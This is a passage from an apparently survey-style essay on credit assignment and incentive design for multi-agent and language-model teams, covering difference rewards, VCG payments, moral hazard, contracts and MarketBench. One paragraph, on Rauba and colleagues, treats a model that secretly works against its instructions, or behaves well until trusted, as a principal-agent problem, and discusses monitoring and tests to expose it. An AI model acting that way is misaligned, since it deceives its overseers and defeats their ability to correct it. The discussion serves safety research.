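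If all nights have a weight of 1, the formula gives its highest weekly total, about 13, when about 6 agents go on each of six nights and the other 132 go on the seventh. The crowded night adds almost nothing to the total. Spreading the agents evenly, 24 to a night, gives a total of about 3. Equal shares push agents towards the even spread, because a visitor's share is always larger on a quieter night. Under the difference reward, a seventh visitor on one of the six quieter nights would earn about −0.03, while an agent on the crowded night earns almost zero, so agents there have no reason to switch.

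The learners behaved accordingly. With equal shares, performance was very poor and got worse as the agents learned. The difference reward led to optimal performance. The team reward eventually did too, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. In a second version, only one night counted, with a weight of 7, and the team reward took 1,250 weeks, more than four times as long as the difference reward. This is strong evidence on learnability, since the team and difference rewards are both factored and differ mainly in how noisy they are. However, the problem is simple, the agents are identical, and no agent's choice in a given week depends on another's choice that week.

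Tumer and colleagues found the same ranking on a harder task, in which agents move around a grid for many steps, collecting tokens of different values. Agents rewarded for their own tokens all chased the most valuable ones and did worse than agents moving at random. The team reward worked with few agents but became less effective as their number grew, while the difference reward stayed close to optimal with 10 agents. An agent that takes a token worth 10 just before another agent would have earns a difference reward of zero, so it learns to collect something else.

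The leader-follower experiment was designed to make the difference reward fail. Each leader chooses a night, and its two followers must go on the same night. A table gives G for each combination of the three agents' nights, including combinations that can never occur. The difference reward subtracts the value of G with the leader removed but the followers left where they were, which is one of these impossible combinations. Suppose night 1 is worth 10 and night 2 is worth 4 when all three attend, while the table gives 12 for the two followers alone on night 1 and 0 for them alone on night 2. The leader's difference reward is 10 − 12 = −2 on night 1 and 4 − 0 = 4 on night 2, so it picks night 2 and G is 4 instead of 10.

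With a table chosen to be as bad as possible in this way, leaders and followers with separate rewards did very poorly. Performance was optimal when each leader and its followers shared a single difference reward, whose subtraction removed all three agents at once. Wolpert and colleagues also tried random groups of three, which did almost as badly as separate agents until week 500, when a program regrouped the agents according to whose choices had moved together. Performance then jumped to the optimum. With randomly generated tables, regrouping at week 2,000 caused a brief dip before performance converged to the optimum. The correlations were easy to find because followers copied their leaders perfectly, and looser influence would be harder to detect.

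### Finding the "without i" term

As the leader-follower case shows, a designer computing $G(z_{-i})$ must know the formula for G, what the other agents did, and whether they would have acted differently without agent $i$. In the bar, no visitor affects another's choice that week, so the designer can subtract one visitor from the night's attendance and apply the formula again, without simulating the bar. An agent needs to know only how many people came on its own night.

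"Without i" can also mean "with i doing something standard". Wolpert and Tumer compared three defaults in a bar problem with 60 agents and 100 runs. The default visitor stayed at home, attended every night, or attended a fraction of each night, in proportion to how agents had behaved during a random warm-up period. No real agent could attend a fraction of a night, but the reward can still be calculated that way. Learning with the average default quickly reached the optimum, and staying at home came fairly close. Attending every night did about as badly as the team reward, even though all four rewards are factored. With that default, the agent's reward also depends on attendance on the six other nights, which adds noise that the subtraction should have removed. When each agent had to attend several nights a week, the every-night default became much more competitive because it was closer to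 what agents typically did.

Better defaults require more information. Computing the reward takes one night's attendance if the default is staying at home, and all seven nights' attendance if it is the average default. Ideally, the reward would subtract the expected value of G under the agent's current mixture of actions, but that mixture changes as soon as the agent starts learning from the new reward. In the grid task, Tumer and colleagues had to approximate this ideal, and their approximation did no better than simply removing the agent.

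If agents react to one another and the designer has a simulator, the designer can rerun the simulation without the agent. *A Study on Teaming Mechanisms in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Matsunami, 2022) proposes a virtual environment of this kind for problems in which the agent's absence is otherwise hard to evaluate. This method requires extra simulation for every agent that is to receive credit. Without a simulator, the designer can train a model to predict G from the joint action and use it to estimate G for joint actions that never happened, but the model's errors will carry over into the rewards.

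In *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization* (2013), Na Li and Jason Marden studied a tighter restriction, where each agent can communicate only with its neighbours. Each agent estimates what the others are doing and passes these estimates to its neighbours. Its objective combines the estimated system cost with a penalty for differences between its estimates and its neighbours'. For smooth convex problems, and under conditions on the communication network, they prove that the game's equilibria coincide with the best solutions to the designer's problem. The game also has a form of potential that learning algorithms can use. This guarantee is stronger than factoredness, because a convex problem has no inferior local optima where agents can get stuck. The result does not cover the question-answering service, where the choices are discrete.

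### Learned credit, 2017 to 2022

When researchers began applying deep learning to multi-agent systems, they mostly kept the team reward and learned how to divide it among the agents. This problem is called *credit assignment*, which *LangMARL* (2026) defines as deriving a learning signal for each agent from a reward they all share. Usually, a model has access to all the information during training, and afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations.

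Value decomposition networks (VDN, 2017) learn a value for each agent's action such that the values add up to the team's expected reward. QMIX (2018) replaces the sum with any combination that rises whenever one agent's value rises. With either method, each agent can choose its own best action, but its ranking of actions cannot depend on what the others are choosing at that moment. In the server example it does depend on this, because A is the better choice only when at most one other agent is there. COMA (2018) is closer to the difference reward. It uses a model that takes all agents as input, called a *critic*, to predict the team's reward for the action an agent took, then subtracts the average prediction over the actions the agent could have taken instead.

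These methods may not have been needed. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments in which agents trained with a standard algorithm on the team reward alone matched them on the same StarCraft video game benchmarks. But those teams were far smaller than the 168 visitors to the bar, and noise from other agents matters less in a small team.

### Teams of language models

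A language model's action can be an entire message, so it has no short list of alternatives to average over, as COMA requires. Value decomposition also fits poorly. It assumes that a higher value for one agent always means a higher value for the team, but Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* that a message may help in one context and do harm in another. They want counterfactual credit mainly to stop free-riding, in which an agent collects the team reward for work that others did. A message can be useless in a run that succeeds but useful in one that fails, and the team reward then reinforces it in the run where it was useless. Their method compares the team's outcome with the outcome when one agent's message is blank.

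Agents that work in text have an advantage over robots and routers, because if everything an agent reads is in a written record, the designer can return to any point in that record, swap in a different message and let the rest of the team carry on. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called C3. At each message, C3 draws several alternatives from the same agent in the same context, runs the team to the end from each one, and credits a message with its average final score minus the average for the other alternatives. The default is in effect the agent's own typical behaviour, as in Wolpert and Tumer's best version. C3 freezes a copy of the agents for each round of training so that their behaviour doesn't change while it makes these comparisons.

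The main test used a two-agent team built from a small open model, Qwen3-4B. One agent wrote a plan for a mathematics problem and the other wrote the solution. Every method used eight runs per problem. C3 generated two plans and four solutions for each, while the two methods it was compared with, MAGRPO and MAPPO, each made eight independent runs. MAGRPO gave both agents the same score for the whole run, which amounts to a team reward. MAPPO used a critic.

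| Source of credit | MATH500 accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Critic (MAPPO) | 69.3% | 92.9% |
| Shared score (MAGRPO) | 74.5% | 93.4% |
| Re-run alternatives (C3) | 82.8% | 93.4% |

These are averages over five training runs. The gain of about 8 points on the harder test, MATH500, is large compared with the variation between runs, which was under 1 point. There was no gain on the easier test. The critic may have done poorly because it ranked alternative messages less accurately than C3 did. Chen and colleagues compared each kind of credit with a reference made from 16 fresh runs per alternative. C3's ranking, from four runs per alternative, had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data.

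It is less clear whether the advantage carries over to bigger teams. Chen and colleagues trained only the two-agent team. For longer chains, they measured how consistently C3 ranked alternative opening messages when they split its runs into halves. The correlation between halves was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. Most of the fall occurred because the choice of opening message had less effect on the final score. In the ten-agent chain it had almost none, so there was little to rank. The method also needs a complete record. If an agent has changed a live database or website, restoring the text does not undo that change. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) also notes that re-running takes more computation as the number of messages and the length of the record grow.

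Smaller comparisons mostly show the same pattern. In *COSAC*, Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained four small models that answered science questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. When the team was rewarded for agreeing on the correct answer, per-agent credit led to a final reward of 0.910, compared with 0.838 for a shared reward. At the other end of the range of team rewards they tested, the shared reward had the higher average, though the error bars overlapped. With only ten questions, both results are weak evidence. *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (2026) compares ways of rewarding agents that jointly manage a memory. Combining a reward for each agent's own subtask with the team's reward worked better than using either alone, and adjusting the team reward to each agent's contribution worked better still.

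Two larger projects nevertheless use a plain team reward. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained groups of four copies of one small model that could message each other but had no assigned roles. A team that solved its problem earned

$$R = 1 - 0.25 \times (\text{share of the team's text allowance used}),$$

and a team that failed earned nothing. For each problem, eight teams tried independently, and everything that a team's members had written received credit according to how far that team's reward was above or below the average of the eight. In one task each agent held a private number, and some agent had to list all the numbers in order. The trained teams, tested with eight agents, solved more than 25 times as many of these coordination problems as the strongest alternative, which means that the alternative solved fewer than 4 in 100. A version that rewarded each agent for its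 own success failed. Jha and colleagues describe it as a social dilemma, and the reward formula suggests why: sending a message uses up text, and the benefit goes to somebody else.

In Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as an organisation of up to nine agents, one of which hires the others. Every agent received the same credit for the total reward, along with some penalties, such as one for hiring too few colleagues. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. On a set of advanced proof problems, the trained model scored 39.0% as an organisation and 23.8% as a single agent. Much of the benefit came from writing more text, since a single agent allowed to write as much as the whole organisation recovered about four fifths of the average gain.

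These results show that small teams can learn from a shared reward, but neither project reports a comparison with per-agent credit, which might work better. Both projects compare many attempts at the same problem, 8 in one and 16 in the other, which removes the luck of drawing an easy or hard problem but not the noise from teammates. Zarov and colleagues doubt that their recipe alone will scale to organisations of hundreds. A designer with four agents and plenty of computing power can reasonably start with the team reward, which needs no counterfactuals. With hundreds of agents, or few training runs, the bar experiments are a good reason to do the subtraction.

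## Paying agents whose costs and effort are hidden

The difference reward works on agents that the designer trains, but agents owned by others respond to money, which someone has to provide. The designer also doesn't know what the work costs each agent or how much effort each agent puts in, both of which would help in setting the payments.

### Asking for costs

Suppose a consumer values a job at 10 cents, and three producers could do it at costs of 3, 5 and 8 cents that only they know. Welfare is highest, at 7 cents, if the first producer does the job. The consumer could run a *first-price auction*, in which the producer that asks for the least gets the job and is paid what it asked. A producer that asks for its cost makes no profit, so all three will ask for more. The first producer would like to ask for slightly less than the second, but it has to guess what the second will ask. If the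 first asks for 6.50 cents and the second asks for 6, the second gets the job and welfare falls to 5 cents.

Overcharging lowers welfare only when producers overcharge by different amounts. If all three added 2 cents, the cheapest would still win. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) makes the same point about auctions where language models bid for the right to answer a query and offer less than it is worth to them.

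The consumer can avoid the guessing by paying the winner the second-lowest bid instead of the winner's own. The first producer then bids 3 and receives 5. It would receive the same payment for any bid below 5, and if it bid above 5 it would lose the job and the 2 cents of profit. The second producer could win by bidding below 3, but it would then receive 3 for work that costs it 5. Each producer does best by bidding its true cost whatever the others do, so the rule is incentive-compatible. William Vickrey analysed auctions of this kind in 1961.

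According to the *revelation principle*, which several economists proved in the 1970s, any outcome that a set of rules achieves in equilibrium can also be achieved by a truthful rule. For example, suppose two producers compete in a first-price auction, and their costs are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. In equilibrium, a producer with cost $c$ asks for $(10 + c)/2$, so a producer with a cost of 4 asks for 7. The designer could instead ask producers for their costs and promise to enter these bids for them. If the producer with a cost of 4 reported 6, the designer would enter a bid of 8. The producer could have bid 8 in the original auction but preferred 7, so it reports 4. The principle makes it much easier to prove that a goal can't be achieved, because only truthful rules need checking. It doesn't guarantee that the truthful rule is practical or that it has no other, worse equilibria.

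The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) payment extends the second-price idea to jobs that need several producers. Each producer reports its cost, and the designer picks the plan with the highest welfare according to the reports. Let $W$ be the welfare of that plan, $W_{-i}$ the highest welfare possible without producer $i$, and $c_i$ the cost that $i$ reports for its part. Producer $i$ receives

$$p_i = c_i + W - W_{-i}.$$

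A truthful producer's profit is therefore $W - W_{-i}$, its marginal contribution to welfare. In the example, $W$ is 7 and welfare without the first producer would be 5, so that producer's profit is 2 and its payment is 5. Removing either of the other producers would leave welfare unchanged, so each makes zero profit.

Producer $i$ does best by reporting its true cost. $W$ already contains $-c_i$, so the reported cost cancels, and the payment equals the worth of the job minus the other producers' costs, minus $W_{-i}$. After producer $i$ subtracts its true cost, its profit is the true welfare of the chosen plan minus $W_{-i}$, which it can't affect. It therefore wants the plan with the highest welfare, and a truthful report leads the designer to choose that plan. Unlike the difference reward in the bar problem, which held the other visitors' choices fixed, $W_{-i}$ allows the other producers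 to adjust to the absence of $i$.

VCG protects only against agents that lie separately. If the second producer agrees to ask for 8 cents, the first receives 8 instead of 5, and the two can share the extra 3.

*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) applies second-price procurement to firms that run language models. The firms bid their average cost of serving a query, and the platform sends queries to the cheapest firm whose quality is high enough. The platform learns each firm's quality over time, so users pay the competitive price only in the long run.

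Language-model bidders may not recognize that truthful bidding is safe. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) used a language model to judge the plans that such agents stated for auctions and similar mechanisms. The judge found that only 2.7% of the main panel's plans explained why truthful bidding is safe, compared with 45% for frontier models. Because an agent can bid truthfully without being able to explain why, the study also measured how far bids strayed from true values. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a similar check, in which three agents have private values of 40, 65 and 90 for an item, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and the test is whether the winner bids 90.

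### Paying for truthfulness

The three producers competed, but the question-answering service has only one search agent and one writing agent, and it needs both to produce an answer. A thorough search costs 3 cents, careful writing costs 2, and the answer is worth 10. Assume for now that the designer can check the quality of their work and that only the costs are hidden. Welfare is 5 with both agents and 0 if either is missing, so each agent's marginal contribution is 5. VCG pays the writing agent 2 + 5 = 7 and the search agent 3 + 5 = 8, a total of 15 cents for an answer worth 10. Even if the consumer pays the full 10, someone has to cover a deficit of 5.

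The deficit arises because the rule credits the same 5 cents to both agents. Competition shrinks the deficit. Suppose a second search agent could do the work for 4 cents and a second writing agent for 3. If only one of the original agents were removed, welfare would still be 4 cents, so each original agent would earn a profit of 1 cent. The consumer would pay them 4 and 3 cents and keep 3.

A designer might try to recover the deficit by charging each agent a fee of 2.50 to take part. A fixed fee doesn't change what an agent gains by lying, so both stay truthful, and with costs of 3 and 2 the budget balances. But the designer must set the fee before learning the costs. If they turn out to be 5 and 4, welfare is only 1, each agent earns 1 before the fee, and both would have done better to stay out.

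Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that no adjustment of this kind can work in general. When agents' costs and values can take any form, only VCG and its variants always pick the best outcome and make truthful reporting each agent's best choice whatever the others do. The variants change each agent's VCG payment by an amount, such as the fee, that doesn't depend on the agent's own report. Neither VCG nor any variant balances the budget in every case.

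One way around this result is to accept a weaker kind of truthfulness, in which honesty is each agent's best choice on average, given the agents' shared beliefs about costs. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a rule of this kind that always balances the budget and picks the best outcome. But the designer has to know the agents' beliefs, and some agents may expect to lose by joining.

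In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied trade between one buyer and one seller, where the buyer's value and the seller's cost are private and neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. They proved that, even with the weaker kind of truthfulness, no rule can produce every worthwhile trade and keep both sides willing to take part without a subsidy. VCG, for example, would charge a buyer with a value of 9 only the seller's cost of 3 and pay the seller 9, which requires a subsidy of 6.

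The welfare lost by doing without a subsidy can be modest. If value and cost are each equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, the best rule without a subsidy allows a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 2.50, and it achieves 84% of the possible welfare. Posting a fixed price of 5 and letting either side refuse achieves 75%.

| Rule for one buyer and one seller | Truth is best | Always the best outcome? | Budget balances? | Both willing to join? |
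|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | whatever the other does | yes | no | yes |
| d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet | on average | yes | yes | not always |
| Best rule without a subsidy | on average | no, 84% of welfare | yes | yes |
| Fixed price of 5 | whatever the other does | no, 75% of welfare | yes | yes |

For most services, a fixed price is a sensible starting point, since it needs no reports and does only 9 percentage points worse than the best rule. The choice of rule matters more when one party is irreplaceable, because competition can't hold down that party's price. A platform owner may do better to recruit a second search agent than to look for a cleverer payment rule.

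### Paying for hidden effort

VCG assumes a producer that wins a job will do it properly. Suppose the designer now knows every cost but sees only the finished answer. This creates what economists call *moral hazard*, where the agent chooses how hard to work and the party paying can't see the choice.

Suppose the writing is careful, and the answer is good 80% of the time after a thorough search and 30% of the time after a quick one. The thorough search costs 3 cents and the quick one costs 1. If the search agent receives $w_G$ after a good answer and $w_B$ after a bad one, it prefers the thorough search when

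$$0.8\,w_G + 0.2\,w_B - 3 \;\ge\; 0.3\,w_G + 0.7\,w_B - 1,$$

which simplifies to $w_G - w_B \ge 4$. A flat fee has no gap between the two payments, so it never makes the extra effort worthwhile. Paying 4 cents for a good answer and nothing for a bad one does, and it costs the service 3.20 on average.

The gap in pay between good and bad answers has to be larger when effort has less effect on the result. If a quick search produced a good answer 70% of the time, the gap would have to be 20 cents. Paying 20 cents for a good answer and nothing for a bad one would cost 16 cents on average, which is more than the answer is worth. The designer could instead pay 7 cents for a good answer and charge the agent 13 for a bad one, so that a thorough agent just covers its costs on average. But an agent without savings can't pay 13 cents, and even a thorough agent would owe it one time in five. Pay that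 depends on results also doesn't reward any part of the work that the results don't measure.

When several agents produce one result, dividing its value among them weakens everyone's incentives. Bengt Holmström proved this in 1982 for teams whose total output $y$ is visible while each member's effort is hidden. If agent $i$ receives $s_i(y)$ and the team shares out everything it produces, the shares add up to $y$ at every level of output, and so

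$$\sum_i s_i'(y) = 1.$$

The derivative $s_i'(y)$ is what agent $i$ gains from one more unit of output. Each agent would need a derivative of 1 to account for the full value of its work, which is impossible for two or more agents at once.

For example, suppose each agent chooses an effort $a$ that adds $a$ to output and costs the agent $a^2/2$. Welfare is highest when everyone chooses $a = 1$. If $n$ agents split the output equally, each receives $1/n$ of what it adds and chooses $a = 1/n$. Two agents then reach a welfare of 0.75 instead of 1, and ten agents reach 0.95 instead of 5.

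The half-share rule in the question-answering service supported good work only because agents could not reduce their effort slightly, and an agent that cut corners lost more than it saved. Holmström's result applies where agents can reduce their effort by small amounts.

His remedy is to bring in an outsider who keeps the money when the team falls short. The ten agents could each receive 1 if output reaches 10 and nothing otherwise. An agent that works slightly less then loses its whole payment. The scheme has a second equilibrium in which nobody works, since no agent would bear a cost of 50 to reach the target alone. The outsider also profits when the team fails, and one piece of bad luck leaves every agent unpaid.

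The team reward gives each agent the full value of its own effort, but paying ten outside agents this way would cost ten times what they produce together.

### Contracts between learning agents

Agents that can see one another's actions can contract directly. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let learning agents agree on transfers of reward before they play a Markov game. In one of their test games, Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples from an orchard, but the apples grow only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean, and cleaning earns nothing. Agents trained on their own rewards therefore neglect the river. Under a contract, one agent can pay another for each piece of waste the other removes.

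Formally, a contract $\theta$ assigns a transfer to every agent in each state and for each joint action, and the transfers always sum to zero. It can also include a payment on signing. One agent proposes the contract and any of the others can veto it. If all accept, each agent remains free to act as it likes, but its reward becomes

$$R_i(s,a) + \theta_i(s,a).$$

Christoffersen and colleagues illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents would do better if both cooperated, but each gains by defecting. Under their contract, a defector pays the other agent 1.5.

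| Choices | Rewards without the contract | Rewards with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 each | −1 each |
| One defects | cooperator −3, defector 0 | −1.5 each |
| Both defect | −2 each | −2 each |

Under the contract, each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Without it, both defect and get −2, so both have a reason to sign.

The main theorem says that if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every *subgame-perfect* equilibrium maximises their total reward. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is its best choice in every state, even in states that play never reaches, so no agent can rely on a threat that it wouldn't carry out. The proof uses the fact that the proposer wants the total reward to be as large as possible, because it must leave each of the others as well off as they would be without a contract but can keep the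 rest through the signing payment.

The result can also be very unequal, because the proposer can keep the gain from cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other agent would get −2 without a contract, so the proposer can charge it 1 to sign. Both then cooperate, and the proposer ends up with 0 while the other agent still gets −2. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who care about fairness could limit the transfers, though this might reduce total reward.

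The theorem doesn't contradict Holmström or Myerson and Satterthwaite, because it assumes that neither effort nor cost is hidden. Every agent sees the full state of the game, and the transfers can depend on what each agent did. Simpler contracts suffice if the next state always shows who departed from the plan. In either case the contract can fine only that agent, which a rule based only on the team's output cannot do. The contract must also be binding, and it must allow transfers large enough to outweigh any gain from departing from the plan. Only one agent must be able to make proposals. If two can, one may steer the game towards a position in which it would do well by refusing the other's offer, which can reduce the total.

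Agents also have to learn which contracts to offer and accept. With ordinary reinforcement learning, they may reject a good contract because they haven't yet learned how to play under it. Christoffersen and colleagues' method, MOCA, therefore splits training in two. For the first nine tenths of the episodes, it draws contracts at random and the agents learn to play under each one. It then fixes how they play, and they spend the last tenth learning which contracts to propose and accept.

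The researchers tested groups of two, four and eight agents in five games, with five training runs for each setting. Agents trained separately on their own rewards did badly in most of the games, as did agents that could make gifts but no binding promises. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts reached the highest possible total reward for every group size. In the three more complex games, MOCA nearly always matched or beat a single controller trained to run all the agents for the greatest total reward. The exceptions were the two-agent versions of Cleanup and of Harvest, a game about overusing a common stock of apples, partly because two agents with plenty of space hardly get in each other's way. In a simple investment game, larger groups did better with a single controller, or with ordinary learning of contracts, than with MOCA.

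A joint controller that had learned to play well would achieve the best possible result, so beating one only means that it had not learned to do so in the time available. The number of joint actions it must consider grows exponentially with the number of agents. Christoffersen and colleagues also wrote the form of each contract by hand and left the agents to choose a single number. In Harvest, for instance, an agent paid a fine for eating an apple where few other apples were growing nearby. Writing that rule required knowing what the agents were doing wrong, and finding the right form automatically remains the harder problem.

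*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is closer to the case of hidden effort. A separate party, the *principal*, offers a series of contracts that pay for observable outcomes. The agent learns a policy for a multi-step task while the principal learns which contracts to offer. Later steps affect how large a bonus the principal needs to offer. In the search example with an 80% or 30% chance of a good answer, the agent needed a bonus of 4. If each good answer also led to another job, on which the agent expected to earn 1, a bonus of 3 would be enough.

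### Whether agents know their own costs

All of these auctions rely on producers knowing what a job will cost them. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, tested whether language models do, and began with a simple model of why it matters. Suppose a finished job is worth 10. A cheap agent costs 1 per attempt and succeeds on half of all jobs. A more capable agent costs 3 and succeeds on 80%, independently of the other. Always using the cheap agent gains 4 on average, while always using the capable one, or running both at once, gains 5. If each agent knows in advance which jobs it can do and bids only on those, the average gain is

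$$0.5 \times (10 - 1) + 0.5 \times 0.8 \times (10 - 3) = 7.3.$$

If the agents know only their average success rates, the buyer can look up the same figures and has no need of an auction.

For the benchmark, six models each read 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of bugs reported in real open-source software, with tests that check whether a fix works. Each model estimated its chance of succeeding in one attempt and the number of tokens, or units of text, that the attempt would use. Fradkin and Krishnan compared these forecasts with actual runs.

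| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | Tokens forecast | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

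The models had similar success rates but very different levels of confidence, and all of them underestimated how much text they would use. Only the two Claude models forecast their results better than a baseline that always predicted the average success rate.

Fradkin and Krishnan then turned the forecasts into bids. With a penalty of 2 dollars for failure and a stated chance of success $p$, a model breaks even at a price of

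$$b = \frac{\text{token cost} + 2(1 - p)}{p}.$$

The auction made truthful bidding the best strategy and set a random price limit between $0 and $1 for each bid. Leaving out token costs, GPT-5.2's average forecast of 63.2% gives a bid of $1.16, which is above every possible limit, while its actual success rate gives $0.48. GPT-5.2 won only 5.4% of the auctions and earned less than 1 cent per task, compared with 38.5 cents with perfect information about which tasks it could solve. Gemini's overconfident forecasts give a bid of about $0.15. It won 84.6% of the auctions and earned 30 cents per task, more than any other model. Overconfidence was profitable only because the models could solve about four in five tasks, and the same bids would lose money on difficult tasks.

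Giving each model its past record reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 10.7 to 6.2 percentage points. Average profit nevertheless slipped from 8.5 to 8.2 cents, because the models estimated their overall success rate better but still couldn't predict which tasks they would fail. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may predict their own performance better.

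### Markets compared with central planners

Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a simple market on 50 of the tasks. Models stated a price and a chance of success, a formula picked the worker, and a different model could try again after a failure. The market solved 29 tasks, while GPT-5.2 alone solved 24 under the same conditions. To test whether the bidding explained the difference, they replaced it with a central router, a single call to GPT-5.2-pro that assigned the tasks to the same six models. The router solved 27. A repeat of the market solved only 23, mainly because Gemini bid too confidently and won tasks it then failed. Giving the bidders their past records raised the market's total to 28.

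These differences are all too small to rank the methods, since two runs of the same market differed by 6 tasks. The benefit over a single model probably came from using a variety of models, which a planner can do just as well. The market was also only partial, because the operator paid all the running costs.

The blog post *Why Coase needs Hayek* reports the opposite result. Putting a frontier model in charge of other models cost four times as much as letting them compete, and the work was worse. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), in which agents pass work along by bidding for it, also finds that auctions beat central planning on accuracy. Its designers didn't trust the models' untrained estimates of their own success and costs. These results are compatible with MarketBench if a market's advantage depends on how good the bids are and how much the central planner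 costs. That cost can range from very little, for a router that makes one call, to more than the work itself, for a manager that supervises every step.

Liu and colleagues' *Markets, not planners* (2026) uses a hierarchy of procurement auctions in which a contractor that wins a job can subcontract parts of it. Subcontracting lets the buyer hire a contractor without knowing who will do each part, but it can also pass inflated prices up the hierarchy. Suppose a contractor uses a second-price auction to buy the whole job from one of three producers, whose costs are 3, 5 and 8. It pays the cheapest producer 5, so it has to ask its own customer for at least 5. A rival that can do the job itself for 4 then wins, even though each auction is truthful and the cheapest producer could have done the job for 3.

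### Language-model teams as principal-agent problems

The economics of delegation, which Rauba and colleagues propose applying to teams of language models, distinguishes two kinds of hidden fact. Moral hazard concerns what an agent does after it gets the work. Adverse selection concerns what the agent was already like beforehand, as when the seller of a used car knows about a fault that the buyer can't see. Rauba and colleagues apply this distinction to two worries from AI safety research. A model that secretly works against its instructions today is a case of moral hazard, and one that behaves well until people trust it is a case of adverse selection. Monitoring and pay for results can deter the first, but the second calls for tests that a model would fail if it were behaving well only to gain trust.

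They answer three objections. The first is that real agents are not rational. They reply that developers train language models to optimise objectives, so the assumption of rationality suits models better than it suits people. The second is that better technology will let a supervisor see everything its sub-agents do. They reply that some of a model's reasoning happens in internal calculations that nobody can read, and that a supervisor with time to check everything would have no reason to delegate. The third is that nobody can design mechanisms that work on such agents. They reply that a designer can restrict the possible outcomes and reward costly effort.

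The second answer is persuasive, and MarketBench gives it some support. Fradkin and Krishnan point out that a market operator could test each model directly, but that success on a particular task remains hard to predict, especially when an agent comes with its owner's tools and data.

The third answer is weaker because adverse selection theory assumes that agents know their own type and may hide it, whereas the models in MarketBench forecast poorly without any strategic reason to. No payment can make an agent reveal information it doesn't have. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest training models to assess themselves and weighting bids by each bidder's past record, much as buyers who care about quality already score suppliers on more than price.

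Rauba and colleagues also admit it is unclear what a contract with a language model would be. A payment affects a model's behaviour only if training turns it into reward, or if the model has some other reason to pursue it. When the model belongs to a company, the payment can at least influence the company, which decides what to train the model to do and which jobs to bid for.

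## Passing consumers' payments back along a chain of producers

An operator that pays producers separately has to determine what each one contributed. When work passes from one producer to the next, the producers can settle this among themselves by buying and selling the unfinished work. Only the last producer needs to deal with the consumer.

Suppose a consumer offers 10 cents for a translated document. Writing a rough draft costs a translator 2 cents, and turning it into a finished text costs an editor 3 cents. The operator auctions the document to translators. The winner writes a draft and auctions it to editors, and the editor that buys it finishes the text and collects the 10 cents.

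An editor can afford to pay up to 10 − 3 = 7 cents for the draft, and several equally good editors will bid the price up to 7. A translator that expects to sell a draft for 7 can afford 7 − 2 = 5 for the document, and competition among translators raises that price to 5. If the operator hands this first payment to the consumer, the accounts look like this:

| Party | Pays | Receives | Cost of its work | Gain |
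|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 10 | 5, and a text worth 10 | none | 5 |
| Translator | 5 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Editor | 7 | 10 | 3 | 0 |

Every payment goes from one party to another, so the budget balances at any prices, which VCG payments can't guarantee.

The translator also has a reason to do good work. Suppose it could spend 1 cent on a careless draft that an editor would need 6 cents of work to repair. Editors would bid only 4 cents for that draft. Before paying for the document, the translator would have 4 − 1 = 3 cents left, compared with 7 − 2 = 5 cents for a careful draft. The translator therefore does what the consumer wants, although it knows nothing about the consumer and only has to predict what editors will pay.

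This works only if editors can recognise a careless draft before they buy it. If they couldn't, and expected half of all drafts to be careless, they would bid about 5.50 for any draft. The translator would then keep 4.50 from a careless draft and 3.50 from a careful one.

### When only one agent can buy

If there is only one editor, it can bid close to zero for the draft, even though the draft is still worth 7 cents to it. By then the translator has spent 2 cents on a draft that nobody else wants. A translator that expects this will leave the market, and the consumer gets nothing despite offering 10 cents for work that costs 5.

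The editor loses too, since it has no drafts left to buy. It would do better to promise translators a price in advance, for example 3 cents. But once a draft exists, the editor does best by bidding low, so something must bind it to its promise. The translator could set a minimum price instead, but then one seller would face one buyer. If their costs are private, Myerson and Satterthwaite's result implies that some worthwhile sales won't happen without a subsidy.

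### From the bucket brigade to the Hayek machine

John Holland developed the first system of this kind in the 1980s, for programs made up of many simple rules called classifiers. *Method of controlling a classifier system*, a patent (Burks and Holland, 1989), describes a classifier with a condition that picks out the messages it responds to, an action it performs on them, and a strength that reflects its past usefulness. In Holland's bucket brigade, strength serves as money. Classifiers that match the current messages bid for the right to post a new message, and stronger classifiers bid more. The winners pay their bids to the classifiers that acted just before them, and the environment pays those that are active when the program succeeds.

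Money therefore moves back one step each time the chain runs. After the first success, only the last classifier is richer. On the next run it bids more, so the classifier before it becomes richer too. In a chain of ten classifiers, the first gains nothing from the reward until about the tenth run.

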